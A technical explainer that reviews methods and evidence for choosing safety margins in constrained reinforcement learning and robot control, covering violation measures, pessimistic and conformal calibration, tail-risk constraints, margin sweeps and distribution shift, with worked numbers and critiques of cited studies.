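The usual tally of violations lets cautious policies offset unsafe ones during training. The Lagrangian method tends to produce both. When the cost rises, the multiplier grows until the agent becomes too cautious. Then the multiplier falls and the cost rises again. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an algorithm can oscillate like this and still have a total violation of zero. Depending on when training stops, the designer may be left with an unsafe policy.

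*Strong violation* counts only the excesses:

Σ max(0, C_t − d),

where C_t is the expected cost of the policy used in episode t. *Strong regret* treats reward in the same way. It adds up how far each policy falls short of the best safe policy, and a policy that earns extra reward by breaking the limit can't make up for a poor one.

C_t is a total over all the steps in an episode, so a high cost at one step can still be offset by lower costs at others. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by limiting each step separately. C_t is also an average over the episode's possible outcomes, so an unlucky, very costly episode adds nothing to strong violation if the policy's expected cost is within the limit.

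### A margin that shrinks during training

Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, shrinks its margin roughly in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the episode number. It also rewards some randomness in the policy and pulls the multiplier towards zero to dampen the swings.

The table compares how strong regret and strong violation grow with the number of episodes T, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

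| Algorithm | Strong regret | Strong violation | Does the guarantee cover the final policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTAUG-CMDP, CPD-PO and OMDPD | √T | √T | No, only an average of policies |
| RPD-OE | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | Yes |
| UOpt-RPGPD | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | Yes |
| FlexDOME | T^(5/6) | Constant | Yes |

Over T episodes, FlexDOME's bounds are Õ(T^(5/6)) on total lost reward and Õ(1) on total constraint violation, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For a million episodes, T^(6/7) is about 139,000, T^(5/6) is 100,000 and √T is 1,000. FlexDOME therefore has a much weaker guarantee on reward than the √T methods, in return for violations that almost stop accumulating. Halving its bound on the reward lost per episode takes 64 times as many episodes.

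The margin must shrink no faster than the errors it covers. In episode t, the violation is at most

max(0, e_t − ε_t),

where e_t combines the errors from optimisation and estimation. The slowest of these errors shrinks like t^(−1/6). Suppose e_t = t^(−1/6) and the designer chooses a margin of 2t^(−1/3). The margin covers the error until episode 64, when both are 0.5. By the millionth episode the error is 0.1 and the margin only 0.02, so each episode can exceed the limit by 0.08 and the total keeps growing.

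A margin of 1.2t^(−1/6) would be at least as large as the error in every episode. A large enough constant margin would be too, but it would keep reducing reward in every episode. Earlier analyses required only that the margins add up to more than the errors, which isn't enough when staying under the limit in one episode can't offset exceeding it in another.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on small random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode. Each action served either the reward or the constraint. Over 80,000 episodes, averaged over five random seeds, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while UOpt-RPGPD and a plain Lagrangian method oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than UOpt-RPGPD. FlexDOME also oscillated when the researchers removed its damping terms, so the margin did not work well alone.

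The experiments used the theoretical margin multiplied by 0.00001. By the paper's formula, the full margin would still be in the thousands after 80,000 episodes, although no episode's total could exceed 5. The proof needs the margin to fall below half the available slack, which would take more than 10²⁰ episodes. The experiments therefore support the design, but the theorem gives no practical guarantee for the margin they used. The experiments also don't show how the method would work with neural networks.

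### Margins sized by uncertainty

FlexDOME's margin depends on the episode number, but an agent may have visited some states often and others hardly at all. *Pessimistic cost estimates* account for this by making the margin larger where the agent has less data. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced OptPess-LP, which adds an allowance to the average cost observed for each action in each state. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. If it is 0.2 after 25 tries, it is 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000.

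A policy passes the test only if its expected total cost, calculated with these inflated costs, stays within the limit. The margin is therefore small for a policy that keeps to familiar states and large for one that visits unfamiliar states. The algorithm also overestimates the rewards of unfamiliar actions so that the agent still has a reason to explore.

At the start, every allowance is large, so no policy passes the test. OptPess-LP therefore needs a strictly safe policy that the designer already knows. It runs this policy until the policy's inflated cost drops below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, it can choose among all policies that pass. With high probability, none of the policies it runs has an expected cost above the limit. The main term in its regret bound is inversely proportional to the known policy's slack.

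Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for cases where the designer knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't have the policy itself. Like FlexDOME, it uses a shrinking margin. Its total violation stays bounded, though this total lets episodes under the cost limit offset episodes over it.

Too much pessimism wastes reward, so later work has mostly tried to shrink the allowance while keeping the guarantee. For S states and H steps per episode, the main term in OptPess-LP's regret bound grows with H³S^1.5. The DOPE algorithm reduced this to H³S, and DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues, reduced it to H^2.5·S. With 100 states and 100 steps, DOPE+'s term is a hundred times smaller than OptPess-LP's, ignoring constants and logarithms. The improvement comes entirely from calculating the uncertainty more tightly.

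Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use mixing to try policies that fail the test. Suppose the limit is 10, a new policy has a pessimistic cost of 16 and the safe policy costs at most 8. Running the safe policy with probability

(16 − 10)/(16 − 8) = 75%

keeps the expected cost at or below 10. If the safe policy costs only 4, the probability falls to 50%, so the agent can explore twice as often. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore first looks for a policy with more slack and then uses it as the new fallback.

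Its regret grows as √T/ρ + 1/(sρ), where s is the slack of the starting policy and ρ is the largest slack that any policy has. Zuo and Stradi prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm that meets the constraint in every episode can improve on this dependence on T, s and ρ. A starting policy with little slack therefore adds regret, but the amount doesn't grow with T. The guarantee covers only the expected cost averaged over the coin toss. In the quarter of episodes that run the new policy, the expected cost could be as high as 16.

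### Whether the limit should be zero

Wagner and colleagues object to positive limits when any cost means a catastrophe. They argue that such a limit mixes the problem specification with a tuning parameter. A limit of 25 collisions may help an algorithm learn, but nobody wants 25 collisions. They accept positive limits for things like battery use or wear.

SB-TRPO aims to reach zero cost gradually. It limits how far each update may change the policy, estimates the largest cost reduction possible within that range, and requires 75% of that reduction. It uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. CPO, by contrast, tries only to reduce cost whenever the policy is over the cost limit. With a limit of zero, this can take up much of training.

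Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the older methods with a limit of 15. The table shows two tasks, one in which a car drives in circles within boundaries and one in which a simple robot reaches goals among hazards. "Clean" is the share of episodes with no violation. "Safe reward" is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Method | Limit | Circle: clean | Circle: safe reward | Goal: clean | Goal: safe reward |
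|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0 | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
| CPO | 0 | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| CPO | 15 | 54% | 8.3 | 69% | 0.29 |
| C-TRPO | 0 | 97% | 0.54 | 88% | −2.2 |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 69% | 11 | 66% | 1.2 |
| RCPO | 0 | 90% | 10 | 85% | −0.01 |
| RCPO | 15 | 61% | 9.4 | 71% | 1.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 15 | 44% | 6.8 | 82% | −0.18 |

The researchers conclude that on easier tasks the higher limit made the methods much less safe without substantially improving reward. This holds for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on the circle task, but CPO and C-TRPO earned far more reward there with a limit of 15. On the goal task, RCPO with a limit of 15 was about as safe as SB-TRPO but earned less reward. A positive limit can therefore get a stuck method to learn, but with a real loss of safety. The researchers tried only limits of 0 and 15, so we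 can infer little about limits of 1 or 2.

The objection is right that one number shouldn't serve as both the specification and the training limit, but a designer can keep a separate number for each and judge the finished policy only by the specification. SB-TRPO also needs tuning, because its required share of the cost reduction is a parameter. Varying that share from 60% to 90% traded reward against safety almost linearly.

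A zero limit also leaves no room for a margin in the limit itself. Costs are never negative, so no policy can go below the limit, and the multiplier can rise but never fall. The negative limits in the AutoCost experiments described earlier were an attempt to get around this. With a zero limit, the margin has to go into the boundary or the cost signal instead. Even then, the harder tasks may stay unsafe, and Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when the policy is in use.

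### Tracking the remaining budget

An agent with a limit of 25 should behave differently after it has used up 24 units than at the start. An ordinary policy can't do this, because the state doesn't include the cost so far. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the state. In its simplest form this is a number z that starts at 1 and changes by

z ← z − c/d,

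where c is the cost of the latest step. Once z is negative, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step in place of its normal reward. With an infinite penalty, any policy that solves the problem at finite cost keeps every episode within the limit with probability one. In practice the penalty is finite, so training only approximates this.

The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm as it is. On a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms with this change kept every test episode within the limit, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some. On a double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian method met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. When the researchers hid the remaining budget from the agent on this task but kept the penalty, the agent became too cautious, leaving much of the budget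 unused and doing the task worse.

Because the budget is part of the starting state, a designer can add a margin after training by giving the agent a smaller budget. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few episodes exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved safety.

In Safety Gym, however, a few episodes still exceeded the limit. In a few others the agent seemed to put safety ahead of the task, which lowered its average performance. Sootla and colleagues did not test several constraints at once, and the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

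### Rare bad episodes

A limit on expected cost lets one episode in ten cost ten times the limit if the others cost nothing. Tightening the limit can guarantee a lower average cost in the worst episodes, but only with a very large margin. To guarantee that the worst tenth of episodes averages at most 25, the designer would have to hold the overall average to 2.5.

Another option is to limit the tail of the cost distribution directly. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constrains CVaR instead of the expected cost.

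Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst tenth for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost in that tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also broke the limit on average, so their high costs were not confined to the tail. CPO on one task is a clearer example of a tail problem because its average cost was 19 overall but 139 in the worst tenth, though it also earned little reward.

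They then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including budget tracking and CVaR penalties, on tasks with many hazards. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, but costs in the worst tenth stayed above about 130, possibly because the hazards lie where the agent has to go. An agent that no longer pursues the task can also stay in a hazard and incur a cost at every step.

Results were much better for simulated running robots with a speed limit. A method with a CVaR penalty kept the worst tenth within the limit in every training run on three of four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. A version that penalised average cost instead also succeeded on both tasks where the researchers tried it, so the CVaR penalty wasn't essential. Ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower cost limit worked too, though the researchers did only one run per setting.

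Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on how often an agent can be safe and still do its task. On two of the running tasks, at least 99.5% of test episodes stayed within the limit, and these typically earned high reward. On a navigation task where the robot had to press buttons, at most 7% of episodes were both safe and high in reward. A designer can check this share before tightening the limit. However, the evidence is only a correlation, because at least one method succeeded on each running task and none succeeded on any navigation task.

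Tail limits are also hard to estimate, since 100 test episodes contain only ten from the worst tenth. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d. It reports that estimates based on counting violations or on CVaR become unreliable when violations are rare, and uses Cantelli's inequality instead. By this inequality, the probability of a result at or above μ + kσ is at most 1/(1 + k²) for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

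Keeping the risk to 10% therefore requires μ + 3σ ≤ d, which tightens the limit on the mean by ε = 3σ. If d is 25 and σ is 5, the average cost must be at most 10. For a 1% risk the margin is almost 10σ, or 50 in this example, so no policy with that much variation can qualify. If the costs followed a normal distribution, 2.33σ would be enough. The agent can also meet the condition by making its costs more consistent, which reduces the margin.

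## Choosing a margin from data and measuring its cost

An error budget needs a bound for every error, and designers often have to guess some of them. Test runs can replace those guesses, and they also show how much performance the margin costs. One procedure is:

1. Run the system many times and record how far it overshoots its plan.
2. Set a first margin from the ranked overshoots.
3. Repeat the same test tasks with smaller and larger margins.
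4. Plot task success against the violation rate per run.
5. Choose a margin from the plot and test it on new runs.

### Setting the first margin

Suppose the designer runs the wall robot 99 times and records how much closer to the wall it stopped than planned each time. To cover 95% of future runs using *conformal calibration*, the designer sorts these overshoots and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. In general, with n recorded errors and a tolerated miss rate α, the margin is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method's full name is *split* conformal prediction, because the errors must come from runs that were not used to tune the system.

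This works if the next run's overshoot is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the previous 99. It then exceeds the 95th smallest of those 99 only when it is among the five largest of all 100, which has a probability of 5% regardless of the distribution's shape.

The argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the 100 results is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement, but runs made while the brakes are wearing out don't, because the later overshoots tend to be larger.

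Steps within a run are not exchangeable either, because their errors are correlated. The simplest remedy is to record only the worst error in each run. The 95% then applies to whole runs, so the designer doesn't need to add up the risk over steps with a union bound.

A 5% chance of hitting a wall is far too high for most purposes, but stricter targets need more data. For a 99% target with 99 runs, the margin is the largest recorded overshoot, so one odd run can determine it. A 99.9% target needs at least 999 runs, because with fewer the rule gives no finite margin.

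The 95% is also an average over all possible sets of 99 runs. If the runs are independent, the share of future runs that a particular margin covers follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). About 44% of calibrations therefore cover less than 95% of future runs, and one in 40 covers less than 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls a result far below the target a bad calibration and notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean. With 999 runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. A designer who has only 99 can instead use the 98th smallest overshoot as the margin, which covers at least 95% of future runs with 96% confidence.

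### Controlling average harm

Conformal calibration treats a 1 cm overshoot and a 50 cm overshoot as equally bad. *Conformal risk control*, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the margin grows. The rule is to take the smallest margin λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss that run i would have had with margin λ, B is the largest possible loss and α is now the tolerated average loss. The extra B stands in for the next run, as if it were the worst possible.

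Suppose the limit is a painted line and the loss is the distance by which the robot crosses it, which can't exceed 0.5 m. With 99 runs and a tolerated average of 0.01 m, the recorded crossings plus 0.5 m may total at most 1 m, so the designer picks the smallest margin that would have kept the total crossing distance to 0.5 m. If the loss is instead 1 for any crossing and 0 otherwise, a 5% target allows four crossings in 99 runs, and the margin is again the 95th smallest overshoot.

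Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They calibrated the program on 1,000 images so that it would miss at most 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.9% on average. Random splitting makes the images exchangeable, but successive runs of a robot may not be.

Requiring that the loss never rise with the margin is a serious restriction. Suppose a run counts as a failure if the robot crosses the line or never reaches its goal. A larger margin prevents crossings but can also keep the robot from its goal, so this loss can fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can then miss its target by almost any amount. Their fix replaces the loss at each margin with the worst loss at that margin or any larger one. That doesn't help here, because the robot always fails with a huge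 margin, so every margin would count as a failure. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some losses of this kind if the method of choosing the margin is stable, meaning that one extra data point hardly changes the choice. Otherwise, the designer can calibrate against violations alone and measure task success separately.

### Sweeping the margin

Starting from the calibrated margin, the designer tries smaller and larger values on the same tasks. Using the same starting positions and random disturbances for every value ensures that any differences in the results come from the margin. The designer can then plot each margin's success rate against its violation rate and discard any margin that another beats on both. To choose among the rest, it is best to set the highest acceptable violation rate first, then take the margin with the most successes among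 those that stay below that limit.

A run should count as a success only if it reaches the goal without a violation. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The agent with the highest success rate also had the highest rate of "dirty" successes, in which it reached the goal after hitting something. One agent's dirty successes contained five collision steps on average. The agents got stuck in 4–6% of episodes when the simulator let them slide along obstacles, and in 43–70% when obstacles blocked them. A sweep in a simulator that allows sliding can therefore make small margins look better than they are.

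The average can also hide which tasks fail more often. With a proximity cost, Hao's simulated arm had no collisions when the pillars were the same size as in training, but 5.7% of episodes ended without reaching the goal. Most of these failures were at the far edge of the goal region, where Hao reports the arm reached 84% of goals, compared with 98% elsewhere. Without the proximity cost, it reached goals in both areas equally often. A designer who needs the far edge would choose a different margin from one who doesn't, so the plot should show the main kinds of task separately.

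Some methods let the designer vary the tolerated risk instead of a distance. Sharma and Sivaranjani did this for a simulated quadcopter flying past an obstacle whose exact position was uncertain. At each step, their controller draws random obstacle positions and must satisfy the barrier condition for all of them. A tolerated risk of 10% required 216 samples, 5% required 484, 1% required 3,045 and 0.1% required 39,618. At 0.1%, the quadcopter took a long detour and needed much more time. Sharma and Sivaranjani judged 5% the best compromise. Two flights at 1% risk intruded into the margin by different amounts, so one flight per setting would not have been enough to compare them.

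### Narrow passages and sudden failure

Success can drop abruptly as the margin grows. A robot 0.6 m wide in a passage 1.2 m wide has 0.3 m of clearance on each side. It can get through with a margin of 0.29 m, but at 0.31 m its planner finds no path and success in that passage drops to zero. A sweep that tried only 0.2 m and 0.4 m wouldn't show where between them the drop occurs.

The shape that the planner uses for the robot can change the margin at which the jump occurs. The robot in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) has a square base 0.6 m on each side. The planner enlarges obstacles by half the base's diagonal, 0.43 m, so that the robot fits at any angle. This leaves only 0.17 m on each side in the 1.2 m passage, so a margin of 0.20 m would block the route, even though the robot has room for that margin when it drives straight.

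Designers can find these jumps on a map before any test. For each passage that the tasks require, the largest usable margin is half the difference between the passage's width and the robot width the planner assumes. If calibration gives 0.32 m and the passage allows 0.30 m, cutting the margin to 0.30 m would accept more violations. It is safer to reduce the errors, for example by driving more slowly there, and then recalibrate at the lower speed.

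### The freezing robot problem

People can block a passage too. In the *freezing robot problem*, a robot's cautious predictions of where people might go cover every path between them, so the robot stops even though a person could walk through. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that even perfect predictions of each person's path don't solve the problem, because people in a crowd make way for each other and a robot that doesn't model this may find no gap.

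*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares planners in simulated crowds. One planner imposed conformal margins as hard constraints, and it froze when the margins grew so large that no plan could satisfy them, as sometimes happened. Against a stream of eight oncoming pedestrians, it had few collisions, but it took 102 s on average and its success rate was 0%. The paper's own planner took 39 s and succeeded in 90% of runs.

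CoCoNav applies the margin in two stages. The planner penalises plans that violate the margin but doesn't forbid them, so it can always produce a plan. A separate check then rejects any plan that doesn't keep the full margin, and the robot looks for a slower or turning manoeuvre that does. If it finds none, it brakes and records that it had no certified action. In a crowd of eight people moving in all directions, adding the check increased the average closest distance from 0.52 m to 0.56 m and the travel time from 26.8 s to 28.8 s.

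### One margin for every situation, or several

A robot may need a large margin when a person is about to turn and almost none when the person is walking away. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed margin with one that depends on the situation.

The safety function is h = d² − 1, where d is the distance in metres between the robot and the person, so the robot should stay at least 1 m away. With a barrier gain of 1, the CBF condition is ḣ + h ≥ 0, apart from a small allowance for the time between updates. Because ḣ depends on what the person does next, which the robot has to predict, the filter requires the predicted value of ḣ + h to be at least a margin λ.

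To size λ, Gonzales and colleagues simulated many encounters and compared the predicted values with the actual ones. They defined the loss as the amount by which the prediction error exceeded λ, and chose the smallest λ that kept the average loss within α = 0.01. Successive steps are not exchangeable, so they used a weighted method from *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which adds a term β to the tolerated average. The fixed filter uses one λ for the whole run. For the other filter, they trained a small neural network to estimate λ at each step from the positions, the distance, the predicted barrier value and the time.

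In the tests with several pedestrians, the simulated people followed a model trained on recordings of real crowds. These tests used five combinations of start and goal, with 100 runs each. In the test with one pedestrian, which also had 100 runs, a person walked straight at the robot and passed it on the left or right at random. The table also includes MPPI, a planner that compares many random sequences of actions.

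| Test and method | Collisions | Constraint violations | Goals reached | Goals reached without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several: plain CBF | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% | 57.6–61.2% |
| Several: fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 21.4–31.6% |
| Several: situation-dependent margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% | 81.8–84.8% |
| Several: MPPI | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% | 43.2–65.6% |
| One: plain CBF | 16% | 57% | 100% | 84% |
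| One: fixed margin | 0% | 1% | 14% | 14% |
| One: situation-dependent margin | 2% | 15% | 78% | 76–78% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For example, if 96.4% of runs reached the goal and 38.8% had a collision, at least 35.2% did both.

With several pedestrians, the situation-dependent margin was clearly the best. Over 500 runs, it had 179 fewer collisions than the plain CBF and reached the goal 58 fewer times. The fixed margin was more cautious than the situation-dependent one, but it had more collisions and reached the goal less often, possibly because a robot that hesitates spends longer among people who may walk into it.

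The result with one pedestrian is less clear. The plain CBF reached the goal without a collision in 84% of runs, more than the situation-dependent margin did. The margin prevented 14 collisions, but 22 fewer runs reached the goal, so whether it was worth having depends on how much worse a collision is than a failed trip. The fixed margin was nearly useless here because it stopped the robot from reaching the goal in 86 of 100 runs. It also required more than twice the control effort of the situation-dependent margin.

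### What the guarantee covers

Gonzales and colleagues also prove that their filter can keep the robot safe at the next step with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is now the tolerated failure probability and not the barrier gain. Their calibration limits only the average excess error, so they convert it into a probability with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with average A exceeds A/γ with probability at most γ. The filter must then require ḣ + h ≥ λ + ε, where

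ε = (α + β)/γ.

With α = 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, ε is at least 1. If the robot and person are standing still, ḣ is zero and the condition requires h ≥ 1, which means a distance of at least 1.41 m even when λ is zero. The paper gives γ as 0.99, presumably meaning 99% safety. Taken literally, that value makes ε only about 0.01 but guarantees just a 1% probability of safety. The filter described for the experiments subtracts λ but leaves out ε, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

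The guarantee would be weak even with ε included, because it covers only one step. A run with one pedestrian has 80 steps, and a 1% risk at each can add up to 80%. To keep the risk for the whole run to 1% with the union bound, γ would have to be 0.000125. ε would then be 80, and the robot would have to stay 9 m from a standing person. A smaller α would reduce ε but would also require a larger λ and more calibration data.

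Gonzales and colleagues don't say whether their measured violation rates of 49% and 53% are shares of runs or of steps, so the rates are hard to compare with the guarantee. If 53% is a share of runs, it is compatible with a 1% risk per step over 80 steps, but if it is a share of steps, it is 53 times the allowed 1%. They acknowledge that the robot didn't quite meet the 99% target and attribute this to errors in the network's estimates of λ. The evidence for their method is therefore the measured collisions and goals.

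Setting the loss to 1 when the prediction error exceeds λ, and to 0 otherwise, avoids the need for Markov's inequality. The average loss is then a probability, so calibration gives the per-step guarantee directly, up to the same β and without ε.

### How many runs a claim needs

If each run has probability p of a violation, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3% and n = 100, this is about 5%, so a hundred clean runs rule out violation rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. For larger n, this upper limit on the rate is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one violation occurs, it takes about 4,700 runs in total.

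In the test with one pedestrian, the fixed margin had no collisions in 100 runs and the situation-dependent margin had two. By the same standard, the collision rate could be as high as 3.0% for the fixed margin and 6.2% for the situation-dependent one. Even if the two margins had the same collision rate, two collisions in 200 runs would both occur with the situation-dependent margin a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't show that the fixed margin is safer. It would take about 2,300 runs with each margin to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate. The difference with several pedestrians, 51 collisions against 15 in 500 runs each, is much too large to be explained by chance.

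Guo and colleagues ran only ten trials for each setting in their main comparison. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. For the same planner and type of crowd, they report a collision rate of 10% in one comparison and 20% in another, a difference of one collision in ten trials. Their finding that oversized margins can freeze a robot is much better supported, because success fell from 90% or more to 20% or less.

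Counting steps instead of runs doesn't solve the problem, because the 8,000 steps in a hundred 80-step runs are not 8,000 independent trials.

A sweep adds another source of error. Suppose a designer tries ten margins, each with a true violation rate of 3%, and does 100 runs with each. There is a 39% chance that at least one margin shows no violations, and the designer may pick it for that reason. The chosen margin therefore needs new runs, and only those should count as evidence of its violation rate.

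### The cost in two factory studies

Factories can express conservatism as lost production time. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, measured it for a two-armed robot that soldered cables onto electric motors without a fence. They recorded the robot's motion and the surrounding people while it made ten motors, and then replayed the recording with different safety rules. Compared with a robot that never slowed down for people, production took

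- 23% longer if the robot stopped whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table,
- 11% longer if the stopping distance followed the ISO separation formula and changed with the robot's speed,
- 9% longer if a neural network detected people and the robot slowed to 70% of its speed before stopping.

The lowest figure comes with less protection. The neural monitor is a research prototype without safety certification. At 70% speed, a collision would stay within the energy limits for hands, arms and torso but reach 2.7 times the limit for the face. The researchers consider contact with the face unlikely because the arms work below head height. The robot would have to slow to about 43% speed to meet the face limit too, which would probably take more time. Ten motors are also a small sample, and a replay assumes that people would have moved the same way under every rule.

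The most productive size for a protective zone depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the robot is first installed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by enter it often and stop the robot each time. A small zone causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly unless it can brake harder, so the smallest zone isn't always the most productive.

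Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked over several shifts and replayed this traffic against each permitted zone. For each zone, they added the time lost to stops and to the lower speed, then recommended the zone with the smallest total. Every zone met the separation requirement for its speed, so the time saved doesn't come from accepting more risk. In one factory cell, the recommended distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across two cells, but they call this figure indicative because the sample is so small.

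Bajrami and colleagues found no other companies willing to take part. Changing a zone that has already passed its acceptance test means repeating the risk assessment, and the two participating companies were reluctant to do that for a gain of this size. The researchers suggest choosing the zone while planning the cell, but the designer would then need traffic data from another source.

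## Whether margins hold when conditions change

Suppose someone mops the floor in front of the wall robot, and its strongest braking falls from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s². Travelling at 1 m/s, it now needs 0.50 m to brake instead of 0.25 m. The reaction distance is still 0.15 m and the position error 0.05 m, so the robot should act when its sensor reads 0.70 m, but it still acts at 0.45 m. If that reading is exact, the wall is 0.30 m away when the brakes take hold, and the robot hits it at 0.63 m/s.

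This happens on every run, and the old data don't show it. Conformal calibration doesn't help, because wet runs are not exchangeable with dry ones. A margin that covered 95% of the dry runs may cover none of the wet ones. With information about the water, the robot could keep its 0.45 m and slow down to 0.76 m/s.

A control barrier function with h = p − v²/4 also assumes braking of 2 m/s². With a perfect sensor, no delay and no added margin, whether the robot stops in time on the wet floor depends on the barrier gain. With a gain of 2 per second, the robot starts to brake 0.75 m from the wall. When the filter first calls for more braking than the floor can provide, the robot still has 6 cm more than it needs to stop. With a gain of 4, it starts to brake at 0.50 m and hits the wall at 0.41 m/s. A low gain can therefore protect against weak braking, but not at every speed. At 2 m/s, a robot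 with a gain of 2 starts to brake 2 m from the wall. That would be just enough if it braked as hard as the wet floor allows from the start, but the filter begins gently, so the robot can't stop in time.

### Larger errors, moved limits and new states

On the wet floor, the assumed braking distance is wrong by 0.25 m, a larger error than before, although the wall hasn't moved. A dirty sensor similarly increases error. A bigger margin protects against such changes if the designer knows how much the errors can grow.

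Other shifts move the true limit. If someone leaves a crate against the wall and the robot relies on an old map, it measures its margin from the wall instead of the crate, even though its errors are no larger than before. The margin can prevent a collision only if it is at least as deep as the crate. The limit also moved when the pillars grew by 5 mm in Hao's robot-arm experiment, and it moves when a policy is given a different cost limit from the one it trained with.

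The controller can also cause a shift by moving the system into states that the calibration data did not cover. Suppose a designer records sensor errors in the middle of a corridor and then adds a proximity cost. The planner now chooses a route past a glass partition, where the laser's distance readings are too long, so the errors change even though the building hasn't. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, describe the same problem in reinforcement learning that starts from recorded data. As the policy improves, it moves away from the behaviour in the recordings, and its value estimates for unfamiliar actions can be much too high.

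New measurements at the site can reveal larger errors and limits that have moved before the system goes into use. But shifts that the controller itself causes appear only when the final controller runs with its margin in place.

### Eight algorithms and new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated diabetes patients to measure the effect of a distribution shift. Every five minutes, a policy could recommend a dose of insulin, a meal or neither. The simulator had ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, and three treatment settings: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. The patients differed in ways the policy could not observe, such as sensitivity to insulin.

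For each age group and setting, the researchers trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on one patient. They then tested each policy on the other nine patients for seven simulated days. *Time in range* is the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The *risk index* scores the danger from low and high glucose, and lower is better.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
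|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

The safety targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patient and neither on the new patients. The eighth, PCPO, never learned the task. On the training patient, the seven exceeded the 80% target by 2.8 to 9.4 points, but on the new patients they lost 8.4 to 12.7 points, and each lost more than its margin.

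Some of this gap may exist because the new patients are harder to treat, since the comparison is between one patient per group and nine others. Training a policy on each test patient would show how much of the gap comes from that difficulty and how much from the patients being unfamiliar. Kwon and colleagues used a single training patient because data on real patients are scarce. A policy trained on many patients might lose less on new ones.

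### The margins in the diabetes filter

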